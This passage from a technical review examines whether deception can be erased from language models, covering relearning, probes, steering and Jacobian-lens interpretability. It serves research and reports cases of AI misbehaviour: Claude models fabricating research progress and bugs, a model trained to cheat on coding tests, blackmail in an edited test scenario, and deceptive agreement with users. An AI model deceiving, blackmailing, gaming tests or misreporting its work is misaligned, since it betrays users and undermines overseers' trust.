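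1. Run both sets of statements through the current model and give each feature f a deception score:

   score(f) = (highest strength of f on deceptive statements) / (average strength of f on true statements + ε)

   where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
2. Remove the highest-scoring features, up to 50 of them, without letting perplexity rise past a set limit.
3. Fine-tune the model for five epochs (passes through the data) on the deceptive statements alone.
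4. Measure the deception score and perplexity again.

The score fell sharply after each removal and recovered during each round of fine-tuning, often to above its previous level. It showed no downward trend over the ten cycles. Meanwhile, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5.

Kapelko argues that this supports the distributed hypothesis. If a few features held the concept, removing them repeatedly should have weakened it, but the model kept developing other ways to represent it. On this account, the rise in perplexity is a side effect of recovery. The removed features probably also did useful work, and the model had to replace them with less effective workarounds, as a brain may do after an injury.

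### Why the score could recover anyway

The deception score divides a feature's maximum strength on deceptive statements by its average strength on true ones. It doesn't use the model's answers, and it doesn't reliably measure whether a feature tracks deception. Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 on one statement in each set of 1,000 and zero on all the others. It is equally common in both sets, but its score is about 10/0.01 = 1,000. A feature with a strength of 10 on every deceptive statement and 1 on every true one would be an excellent sign of deception, but it scores only 10. Kapelko's procedure may therefore have removed mostly rare features.

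Another problem is that the recovered scores seem to come from a dictionary that Kapelko considered invalid. In an early version of the experiment, Kapelko blocked the same features throughout, and perplexity reached 120 after the first round of fine-tuning. Kapelko concluded that fine-tuning had changed the model's representations so much that the old dictionary no longer applied. The final version chooses features again in each cycle, but it also counts every previously removed feature as zero, which makes sense only if the dictionary stays the same.

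The behaviour would have returned even if the erasure had been perfect, because the retraining teaches it directly. A model that had never encountered deception would also learn to write false statements after five passes through 1,000 of them.

Kapelko acknowledges that removing random features would have been a useful control. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, had already run a similar control on the same model. They trained DistilGPT-2 to label names of people, places and organisations, disabled the half of its neurons that responded most to place names, and retrained it on the labelling task. For comparison, they disabled a random half instead. F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, changed as follows:

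| Neurons disabled | Before | After disabling | After eight epochs of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most responsive to place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.507 |
| Random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.453 |

The model recovered in both cases, and removing random neurons hurt its performance more. Recovery after retraining is therefore not evidence that the researchers removed anything specific to a concept, let alone that the concept was distributed.

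Lo and colleagues offer some evidence that models rebuild concepts from related parts. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, one neuron that responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" after retraining. Neurons that came to respond to place names had often responded to something similar before retraining, but the researchers caution against drawing a firm link.

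Fine-tuning alone could also explain why the model's perplexity rose in Kapelko's experiment. Over ten cycles, the model trained on the same 1,000 false statements about 50 times, and most of the rise came during the fine-tuning phases. Kapelko attributes the rise partly to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites old skills, but that can happen without any ablation. Fine-tuning an intact DistilGPT-2 for the same 50 epochs would show how much of the rise depended on removing features.

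Kapelko's results fit three explanations equally well. The concept may be distributed, the model may have relearned a localised concept from its training data, or the features may have had little to do with deception.

### Removing other concepts from the weights

A stricter retraining test leaves the answers out of the training text. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, ran one after erasing eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium. Their method, PISCES, edits the feed-forward layers' weights. Each layer's output is a sum,

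output = Σ a_i v_i

where a_i is the activity of neuron i and v_i is a fixed list of weights that the neuron adds to the residual stream. An SAE trained on such outputs can also break down each v_i into features. The researchers look for features that raise or lower the probability of words related to the concept, check them by hand, and find the neurons whose weights contain them most strongly. They then edit those features and rebuild the weights.

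The edit sets each chosen feature's strength to a negative multiple of the highest strength found in any neuron's weights. This reverses the feature instead of just deleting it, so part of the effect may come from pushing against the concept.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested for relearning by fine-tuning each edited model on text about the erased concept, with passages that answered the test questions removed. The table gives each score as a percentage of the intact model's score. RMU is a common unlearning method that trains a model to scramble its activations on unwanted topics, and MEMIT is a method for rewriting individual facts.

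| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar topics | General knowledge (MMLU) | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MEMIT | 16.1% | 38.0% | 56.9% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |

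On Llama, PISCES and RMU give almost identical results before retraining, but RMU's erasure nearly disappears afterward. More of PISCES's erasure remains, though more than half of the original accuracy still returns. The training text left out the answers, so much of the knowledge probably remained in the weights. Some of the regained accuracy might instead come from better guessing, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no model that had never read about Harry Potter.

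Gemma edited with MEMIT resisted relearning as well as Gemma edited with PISCES, but it also lost over 40% of its general knowledge score. A badly damaged model may fail to relearn a concept because it has trouble learning anything, so resistance to relearning doesn't by itself show that the erasure succeeded.

PISCES would be hard to apply to deception. It worked best on concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse on uranium, which lacked them. It also selects features by the words they promote, so for deception it would probably select features that promote "lie" and "fraud". With those features removed, a model might be unable to discuss fraud but still able to commit it.

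Some of the surviving knowledge may be in the model's token embeddings, which PISCES doesn't edit. An embedding is the fixed starting activation that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, removed traces of 18 concepts from these embeddings as well as from later layers. After retraining, Llama-3.1-8B answered 35% of multiple-choice questions about the erased concept correctly, compared with 70% and 76% for two earlier methods that left the embeddings unchanged. Guessing would get 25% right, and the intact model scored 84%.

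Adding the embedding edit to those two earlier methods also cut their scores after retraining, to 47% and 52%. But the edit had side effects. After the researchers erased Valentine's Day, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose but fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. An eraser that removes deception at layer 12 likewise leaves the embeddings of "trick" and "fool" intact, and the model could relearn deception from them when retrained.

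### Relearning speed as a measure

The accuracy a model reaches after retraining depends on how long the retraining lasts. Researchers can instead measure how much training the erased model needs to regain a skill, and compare that with a model that never had it. Borrowing a term from memory research, the difference is a saving:

saving = 1 − (training the erased model needs) / (training the never-had-it model needs)

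A saving of zero means the erased model has no head start in relearning the concept, and a saving close to 1 means it needs almost no retraining.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how quickly erased knowledge of biology returns in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. A model unlearned with RMU took only 50 steps of retraining to match an ordinary model at predicting biology articles. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment took 350. The unlearned model therefore took about 86% fewer steps, which means RMU had hidden the knowledge but left most of what the model needed to recover it.

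Shilov and colleagues' own method reserves a small set of attention heads and neurons before training starts. Biology articles update only this set, which is zeroed at the end of training. The resulting model also took 350 steps to relearn biology, so its saving was zero. Because it was slightly worse at general text, they also compared it with filtered models that they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance. In the later stages of retraining, it relearned at about the same rate as a model whose training data left out only the biology articles. General damage may explain part of its resistance, but it clearly resisted relearning better than the RMU model.

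Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that a model can behave as if it never had a skill and still relearn it quickly. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. The same happened with multiplication and division.

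A network trained from random weights to copy the English-only model had no such head start. The head start therefore came from the bilingual model's old weights, much like the weight *a* in the two-weight network. A model could pass every behavioural test for the absence of deception and still have a similar head start in relearning it.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found the same pattern in Llama 2 models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. These models recovered the facts more readily than a model retrained without those facts.

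Slow relearning is harder to interpret. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of a model's training data and also regularly trained the model to predict such documents badly. At about one billion parameters, the model needed 20 times as much retraining as one trained on the filtered data alone. The formula gives a saving of about −19. This reflects that the extra training had made medicine harder to learn, since a model can't know less than nothing about it. *UNO* (2025) reports mixed results for image generators. Models that had unlearned a handwritten digit recovered it less readily than a model that had never seen it, while models that had unlearned a facial attribute recovered it more readily.

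A large positive saving is good evidence that some of the concept survived the edit, if the two models are otherwise similar. A saving of zero or less could mean that the concept is gone, or that the edit made it harder to learn.

### Deception that returns after ten steps

The closest test on deception is in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026). In most of its examples, a system prompt tells a model to please a user who has stated something false. The model counts as deceptive if it agrees with the user but answers correctly when asked neutrally. Tang and Khanna trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models to notice the pressure and answer honestly anyway. Deception fell from 66.6% to 1.0% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in a DeepSeek model.

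Ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers to ten new questions reversed the effect of the honesty training. An automatic check then flagged 71.8% of QwQ's answers to other questions and 77.7% of the DeepSeek model's, about as many as before the honesty training or more. But 100 steps of training on honest answers brought back almost no deception in a closely related version of the method, so the deception returned because of the deceptive examples and not because of further training in general.

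Tang and Khanna also tried to measure how much of the return was new learning. They trained the original models on ten such deceptive answers and looked only at questions those models had previously answered honestly. The models now answered 44% and 31% of them deceptively, so deception seems to return more easily than it first arises. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because those are the questions on which the original models were least prone to deception.

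This method changes when a model deceives. It was not meant to erase the concept, because the model must still recognise the pressure to resist it. Probes showed that both models still detected the pressure after the training. The training had added an opposing shift in the late layers, and a few steps of further training could cancel that shift without rebuilding any knowledge of deception.

Retraining text can also restore an answer format without restoring a concept. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made Llama 2 forget the names of ten invented authors. Retraining it to name other authors in similarly worded sentences brought back more of the forgotten names than retraining it on other facts about the original ten. If a model has stopped giving the wrong answer "Sydney" on request, retraining it on other wrong answers may mainly restore the habit of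 giving wrong answers.

### What a fair test on deception would need

The hardest requirement to meet is a model that never had the concept. Deception appears throughout novels, news, history and law, so filtering it out of a large model's training data would change much else. A small model trained on simple children's stories is more realistic. Researchers could generate two versions of the same collection, replacing every deception in one version with an honest mistake. For example, Mia might lie that the biscuit tin is empty in one version, but say so in the other because she looked in the wrong tin. Models trained on either version would learn about false beliefs, but only the model trained on the stories with lies would learn about deceiving people.

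The researchers would then erase deception from that model and retrain both on the same new stories about trickery. Several details could change the result:

- The eraser has to stay in place during retraining. If the researchers switch it off, the concept may return before the model has learned anything. With the eraser in place, the earlier layers may learn to write the concept along another direction, so a new probe should follow each stage.
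- The stories should omit the test answers and use different sentence patterns. Training on explanations and testing on detection and planning would make it harder for the model to pass by copying a format.
- Both models should get the same number of steps, with tests throughout. Yoon and colleagues found that recovery can peak partway through, and that comparing models after one pass through datasets of different sizes gives the larger dataset more updates. Lee and colleagues also tried several learning rates and used the one that restored the skill fastest.
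- A third model should lose a random subspace of the same size. All three should also learn an unrelated new concept, such as bartering, to show whether the erasure has slowed learning in general.

The tests should score explaining, detecting, planning and enacting deception separately, because the saving may differ among them. Suppose a model that never had the concept needs 350 steps to learn to mislead a listener and 350 to learn to explain why Mia lied. If the erased model needs 50 steps for misleading and 340 for explaining, the erasure would have left most of what the model needs to mislead people but little that helps it explain a lie. If it instead needs 340 for misleading and 50 for explaining, the erasure would have removed much of its ability to deceive and left its understanding nearly intact.

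## Whether understanding deception and practising it use the same representations

No published experiment appears to have erased a deception representation and then tested whether the model could still explain, detect or plan deception. The evidence on whether these abilities use the same representations as lying is therefore indirect, and it is mixed.

### Bluffing after honesty training

The nearest experiment used retraining rather than erasure. Tang and Khanna trained QwQ and a DeepSeek model to stop agreeing with users' false claims, then tested whether the models could still deceive where it does no harm. They wrote 60 prompts in six categories: bluffing in a game, inventing an alibi for the culprit in a murder mystery, writing lines for a deceitful character in a story, arguing an assigned side, giving wrong answers for fun, and keeping a surprise party secret.

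One of the training methods teaches the model to reproduce, under pressure, the reasoning and answer it gave without it. This cut QwQ's deception on new questions from 66.6% to 0.7%. Outside the secret-keeping category, both the original models and those trained this way failed at most 3 of the 50 prompts. A model can therefore stop going along with falsehoods and still bluff when a game calls for it.

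The test would have missed a partial loss, because a model passed a prompt if either of its two replies succeeded. The test also had models deceive, but not explain or spot deception. And since the training left the models' internal signal for the pressure in place, the result doesn't show what removing that signal would do.

On 30 further prompts that tested secret-keeping, the retrained models kept only 2 secrets each, compared with 27 for the original QwQ and 28 for the original DeepSeek model. This drop doesn't show that keeping a secret and flattering a user rely on the same mechanism, because QwQ also became worse at following harmless instructions. It obeyed "never use commas" every time before the retraining, but only 20% of the time afterwards.

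The reasoning QwQ had learned to copy never mentioned the prompt that applied the pressure, so the model had apparently learned to ignore prompts of that kind, including the ones that contained secrets. Tang and Khanna then added a sentence or two acknowledging the pressure to the training examples, and trained the models on harmless instructions. QwQ now kept 28 secrets and the DeepSeek model 25, while deception stayed below 3% in both. The models could still conceal information, and had failed to do so earlier because they lost track of their instructions.

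### Recognising deception while predicting more of it

The reverse experiment is to make a model more inclined to deceive and check whether it still recognises deception. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 scenarios in which the target answer was the unethical option. None of the examples contained an instruction to deceive.

They then showed the model two of its own responses to the same prompt, one deceptive and one not, and asked which it would be more likely to write. In a separate test, they showed the model one response at a time and asked whether the response was deceptive. Another language model had labelled the responses as deceptive or not. The table gives results for two sets of prompts, ThoughtCrime (ethical dilemmas) and DeceptionBench (situations with conflicting incentives).

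| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the deceptive response as its own, ThoughtCrime | 9% | 48% |
| Picks the deceptive response as its own, DeceptionBench | 31% | 74% |
| Recognises deceptive responses, ThoughtCrime | 88% | 95% |
| Recognises deceptive responses, DeceptionBench | 95% | 99% |

The model's predictions about its own behaviour changed a lot, but its recognition of deception didn't suffer. This fits the idea that a disposition to deceive is separate from the ability to detect deception. However, when the model picks a response as typical of itself, it is only predicting its behaviour. The recognition test was also easy, because each response included the model's written reasoning, which could state the plan to mislead outright. A harder test would require the model to distinguish Tom's lie about the museum's closing time from an honest mistake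 in the same words.

Other training changed both models' answers and their judgement of what was true. Asad and colleagues tested models that earlier researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B rated these false answers, on average, as 84% and 87% likely to be true. Other models, which gave false answers because a prompt asked for them, gave those answers average ratings of 5% to 12%. The triggered answers look more like mistakes than lies, so they are weak evidence about whether the models still understood deception. Researchers who train or edit a model should therefore check whether it judges its false answers to be true before calling them deceptive.

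### Looking for recognition while the model deceives

If detecting deception and enacting it share a direction, a probe fitted during one should respond during the other. Asad and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They recorded each model's activations just before it gave its verdict on a response, and fitted a probe to separate deceptive responses from the rest. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 even when the models saw the final answer and its explanation but not the reasoning.

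The researchers then applied the same directions to activations recorded while each model was *writing*. They compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, one deceptive and one not, and averaged the activations over each response. The deceptive response scored higher in 66% to 69% of pairs, but between 26% and 54% of random directions separated the pairs at least as well.

Asad and colleagues report only that they found no evidence of the recognition signal during writing, which doesn't show that the models use different representations for the two tasks. Their test had little chance of finding the signal because so many random directions also did well. A few strong components dominate the averaged activations, and the largest follows the length of the response, so any direction that overlaps with it will separate long responses from short ones. The prompts may have interfered too. In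 GPT-OSS-20B, the probes also separated pairs in which both responses had the same label but only one came from a prompt asking for a falsehood.

When the researchers used only the tokens of the final answer, the Qwen probes scored 75% and 78%, and 14% and 8% of random directions, respectively, matched those scores. This suggests a shared signal but doesn't establish one. A more sensitive test would whiten the activations first, as LEACE does, so that length no longer obscures other signals.

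The probe may also have been applied in the wrong place. Asad and colleagues fitted it at the token before a verdict, then used it on the tokens of a response. A model could represent deception in both places but in different directions, as a comparison of two kinds of lying shows.

### Two kinds of lying that share part of a direction

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B was instructed to tell with lies it told without being told to. Every prompt described a situation, stated a fact and asked a question about it. Some prompts instructed the model to be honest, to invent something or to leave something out, while others gave it only a reason to mislead. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) had already tested whether probes trained on instructed deception also work on spontaneous deception. Luikham also tested the reverse,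 using probes trained on spontaneous deception, and added steering.

For each kind of lying, Luikham defined a direction as the difference between the average deceptive and average honest activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. At layer 35, averaged over the tokens of the response, the cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.52 for inventions and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were only 0.05 and 0.01.

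These numbers allow a rough prediction about erasure. If a and b are directions of length one with cosine c, projecting out a turns b into b − ca, which has length

√(1 − c²)

With c = 0.52, projecting out the instructed direction would leave 85% of the gap between the average honest response and the average spontaneous invention. Because the averages would still differ, the LEACE theorem implies that a linear probe could still detect spontaneous lying. An erasure based only on instructed lies might pass every check on instructed lies and still leave most of the signal for spontaneous ones.

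The shared part is still useful for detection and steering. Probes trained on spontaneous deception identified instructed deception with 98% accuracy, and those trained on instructed deception identified spontaneous deception with at most 89%. On prompts that tempted the model to leave something out without instructing it to, an automatic judge gave its responses an average omission score of 50 out of 100. Subtracting the instructed direction lowered the score to 17, and subtracting the spontaneous direction lowered it to 14. Steering can work with a partly matching direction because it pushes activations a long way and doesn't have to remove everything.

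The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, even though a probe for spontaneous deception was right only 53% of the time there. A direction can therefore control lying even if it comes from a token where a probe detects deception poorly. This makes the recognition probe's failure in Asad and colleagues' experiment less surprising, and much less informative about whether understanding deception and practising it use the same representations.

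Training results also suggest that understanding deception and practising it partly share representations. When Tang and Khanna trained QwQ on just 90 examples of refusing to lie for an assigned persona, its rate of deceptively agreeing with users fell from 66.6% to 7.4%. But when they tested their models as stock traders, several versions of the training reduced the number of illegal trades, and none reduced concealment once a model had made one.

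These behaviours are all ways of enacting deception. If two ways of enacting it share only about half a direction, there is no good reason to assume that reading about a liar uses the same direction as either. Smith and colleagues, who argue against assuming a common core for all deception, also note that a model that hides a stock tip in a made-up scenario may be playing a role, or may take the background information as an instruction to play one. A direction taken from such transcripts might represent acting a part, and so could overlap with whatever the model uses to write fiction. Erasing it could then damage the model's ability to write a deceitful character without affecting its understanding of deceit.

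Shkolnikov found a similar problem with treating all misleading statements alike. Some misleading reports came from models that had not earlier committed to hiding anything, so there was no plan that researchers could find or erase.

### What a model can report and what it does automatically

A model can represent the same information in two forms, using one to talk about something and the other to do it. The best evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which examined Anthropic's Claude models with the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction that makes the model more likely to say that token now or later.

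To build it, the researchers take an activation h at some layer and calculate how a small change in it would affect the final layer's activations, both at the same token and at all later ones. They average the answer over many tokens and 1,000 ordinary prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Let W be the matrix that converts the model's final activation into a score for each token. Each row of WJ is then the direction for one token, and the largest scores in WJh, after rescaling, show which words the activation tends to make the model produce. Averaging keeps directions that promote a word in many contexts and cancels those that do so in only one.

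For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation's components along "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model had evidently been using "spider" to work out the number.

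The same kind of swap separated talking about a language from using it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish followed by a question, and swapped "Spanish" and "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
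| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers in the first two tasks changed on nearly every trial, while those in the last two were largely unaffected. "Spanish" was about equally visible through the lens in all four tasks, so the model could represent the word without using it.

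Deception might work the same way. A model could use one representation to say "Tom lied" and another to tell a lie, and erasing the first would leave the second intact. But the tasks in the Spanish experiment don't divide into understanding and practice. Noticing a French sentence in a Spanish passage is a form of detection, and that ability survived. Telling a convincing lie may also have more in common with naming an author than with continuing a sentence, because the liar has to hold back one answer and work out another.

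### Removing the reportable part

The researchers also removed the reportable representations wholesale, by projecting out the ten most active lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would disrupt unspoken reasoning without blocking the words the model was about to say.

When the edit covered the widest band of layers, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while the model's predictions on ordinary text changed much less. The edit also affected some tasks more than others in a set of fourteen that included questions of this kind. Sonnet 4.5 kept scores at or near its usual level on a multiple-choice exam, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, and on finding answers in a passage. Its scores for analogies, summaries,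 translations and sonnets dropped well below those of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its mathematics scores fell less when it could write out its working.

These results suggest that asking for explanations would be a more sensitive test of such an edit than asking for classifications. Sorting transcripts into "lie" and "mistake" resembles the classification tasks that survived, while having the model explain in its own words why Mia told her brother that the tin was empty resembles the tasks that didn't. Multiple-choice questions alone could therefore miss a lost ability to explain. However, a failure to explain might occur because the edit removes whatever the model is representing at the time, rather than deception specifically. The model's answers about the flight attendant story would show whether this had happened.

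The researchers recorded the average activation for prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and split each average into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Yet when the researchers asked the model to think of, say, a sport, and swapped the lens part for that of another sport, the new sport became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder at equal strength, this happened in 5% of trials.

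A researcher who removed only the direction for "lie" would therefore leave most of the model's representation of lying in place, and a new linear probe would probably still find it. LEACE would remove the whole difference between the averages, including the lens part. The two edits could have different effects on the model's ability to explain a lie, even though both would count as removing deception.

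### Words for fakery inside the model

The lens showed words connected with deception both when a model was detecting it and when it was practising it. In one test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 forged search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. While the model read them, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection". The model didn't mention the forgery and instead reported research progress it had made up. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one. The lens showed "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception.

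This gives some support to a shared representation, since "fake" is a single direction at each layer of a given model. But the two cases involve different models, and "fake" can describe someone else's web page or a model's own plan. Removing the direction in both situations would show whether each depends on it.

A word's presence in the lens doesn't show that the model intends anything. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. The model recognised the opportunity for blackmail, and the lens showed many words such as "leverage" and "threatening", but the model never attempted it in 180 runs.

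In another case, researchers trained a model to cheat on coding tests. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick", words that were almost absent in an otherwise similar model without this training. The words had already appeared after the model was trained on documents describing ways to cheat, and the reinforcement learning that then taught it to cheat strengthened them. At first, the words may therefore have reflected knowledge about cheating more than a disposition to cheat. Erasing the representations behind them could remove that knowledge and leave the habit, or the reverse.

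The closest thing to an erasure test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the blackmail scenario. The scenario was invented, so a model that recognises this is seeing through a deception. The researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", from the middle layers. Sonnet 4.5 then said that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

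The drop to 3% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers removed exactly the directions that lead the model to say those words. The blackmail is stronger evidence, because it suggests that in some runs the model had also stopped acting on its suspicion. The edit had therefore probably impaired a kind of detection as well as the vocabulary for it. Even so, the model refused in 167 runs, often because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong. The experiment didn't test whether the edited model could still spot a lie told by one character to another.

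The strongest sign that talking about honesty and acting honestly can use the same representations comes from a training experiment with Haiku 4.5. Researchers interrupted the model partway through various tasks and asked it to reflect, for instance on the most honest thing it could do. They trained it only on answers to these questions, and those answers drew on Anthropic's written principles for the model. Its behaviour then improved on tasks without interruptions. Concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" had become active during those tasks, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

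Here, something the model learned by talking about honesty affected how it behaved. But the training may have created that connection, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary model's understanding of deception is already connected to its own lies. The result also concerns principles of good conduct in general, and honesty was only one of them.

### Rebuilding deception from its parts

Even if a model uses the same representation to explain deception and to lie, it might still pass a test of explanation by rebuilding the representation that researchers erased, much as it infers "spider" from mentions of webs and legs.

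The researchers who developed the Jacobian lens observed this kind of rebuilding directly. In 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, they swapped the model's representation of that step for another, for example China for France. Swapping only the lens part changed the answer accordingly in 61% of cases, and swapping only the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the lens part at its original values in every layer, the figure dropped to 6%. Later layers had apparently been reading the altered remainder and writing the substituted step back into reportable form.

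If an eraser removes only the reportable form of "lie" at one layer, the model could still use the concept at later layers. The natural precaution is to remove it at every later layer too, as in concept scrubbing. But a model that can still track what each character believes and wants may not need the concept of a lie to explain what happened. If Mia knowingly misled her brother, a model can predict that he won't trust her next time, whether or not it represents the word "lie".

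How fully a removed concept returns depends on the model's architecture. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* compared two models that run the same layers repeatedly. One of them, Ouro, which withstood the removal of one concept direction but not of ten, runs 48 layers four times and tends to reconstruct the original content in each loop. An edit therefore has to continue through all the remaining loops to last.

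The paper traces this to the way Ouro passes information between loops. Given a riddle about the currency of a boot-shaped country, Ouro represented "Italy" in both its second and third loops, although the word wasn't in the prompt. But the lens's averaged linear map from one loop to the next carried over only about a tenth of the "Italy" signal. The paper's explanation is that each loop ends by converting its conclusions into something close to words, which the next loop encodes again. Huginn, the other model, recurs 16 times and carries its content forward. Edits to it worked only within about two recurrences of the output they were meant to change.

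An ordinary transformer has no such loops within a single forward pass, but a similar loop occurs when it writes out its reasoning, so an erasure must also cover the tokens it writes.

### Erasing each side separately

Researchers could run the most direct experiment on this question with existing tools. They could fit one eraser on activations recorded while a model reads about lies and honest mistakes, and another on activations recorded while the same model lies and answers honestly. They would apply each eraser at every layer, confirm that new probes fail, and then run all four tests of explaining, detecting, planning and enacting deception.

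Partial overlap would make the results harder to read than a simple yes or no. Suppose the direction for reading about lies and the direction for telling them have a cosine of 0.5, about the same as Luikham found for inventions under the two kinds of lying. If later layers read the order to lie along the second direction, projecting out the first reduces that signal by c², or a quarter. In the earlier bottleneck example, the preference for the true answer was

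s = 2 − 5m

where m is the strength of the order to lie. Cutting m from 1 to 0.75 changes s from −3 to −1.75, and the model still lies every time. An unchanged rate of lying would suggest that the two abilities use separate representations when in fact they share a good deal. Comparing the scores of the true and false answers would reveal the shift, so researchers should record those as well as the answers themselves.
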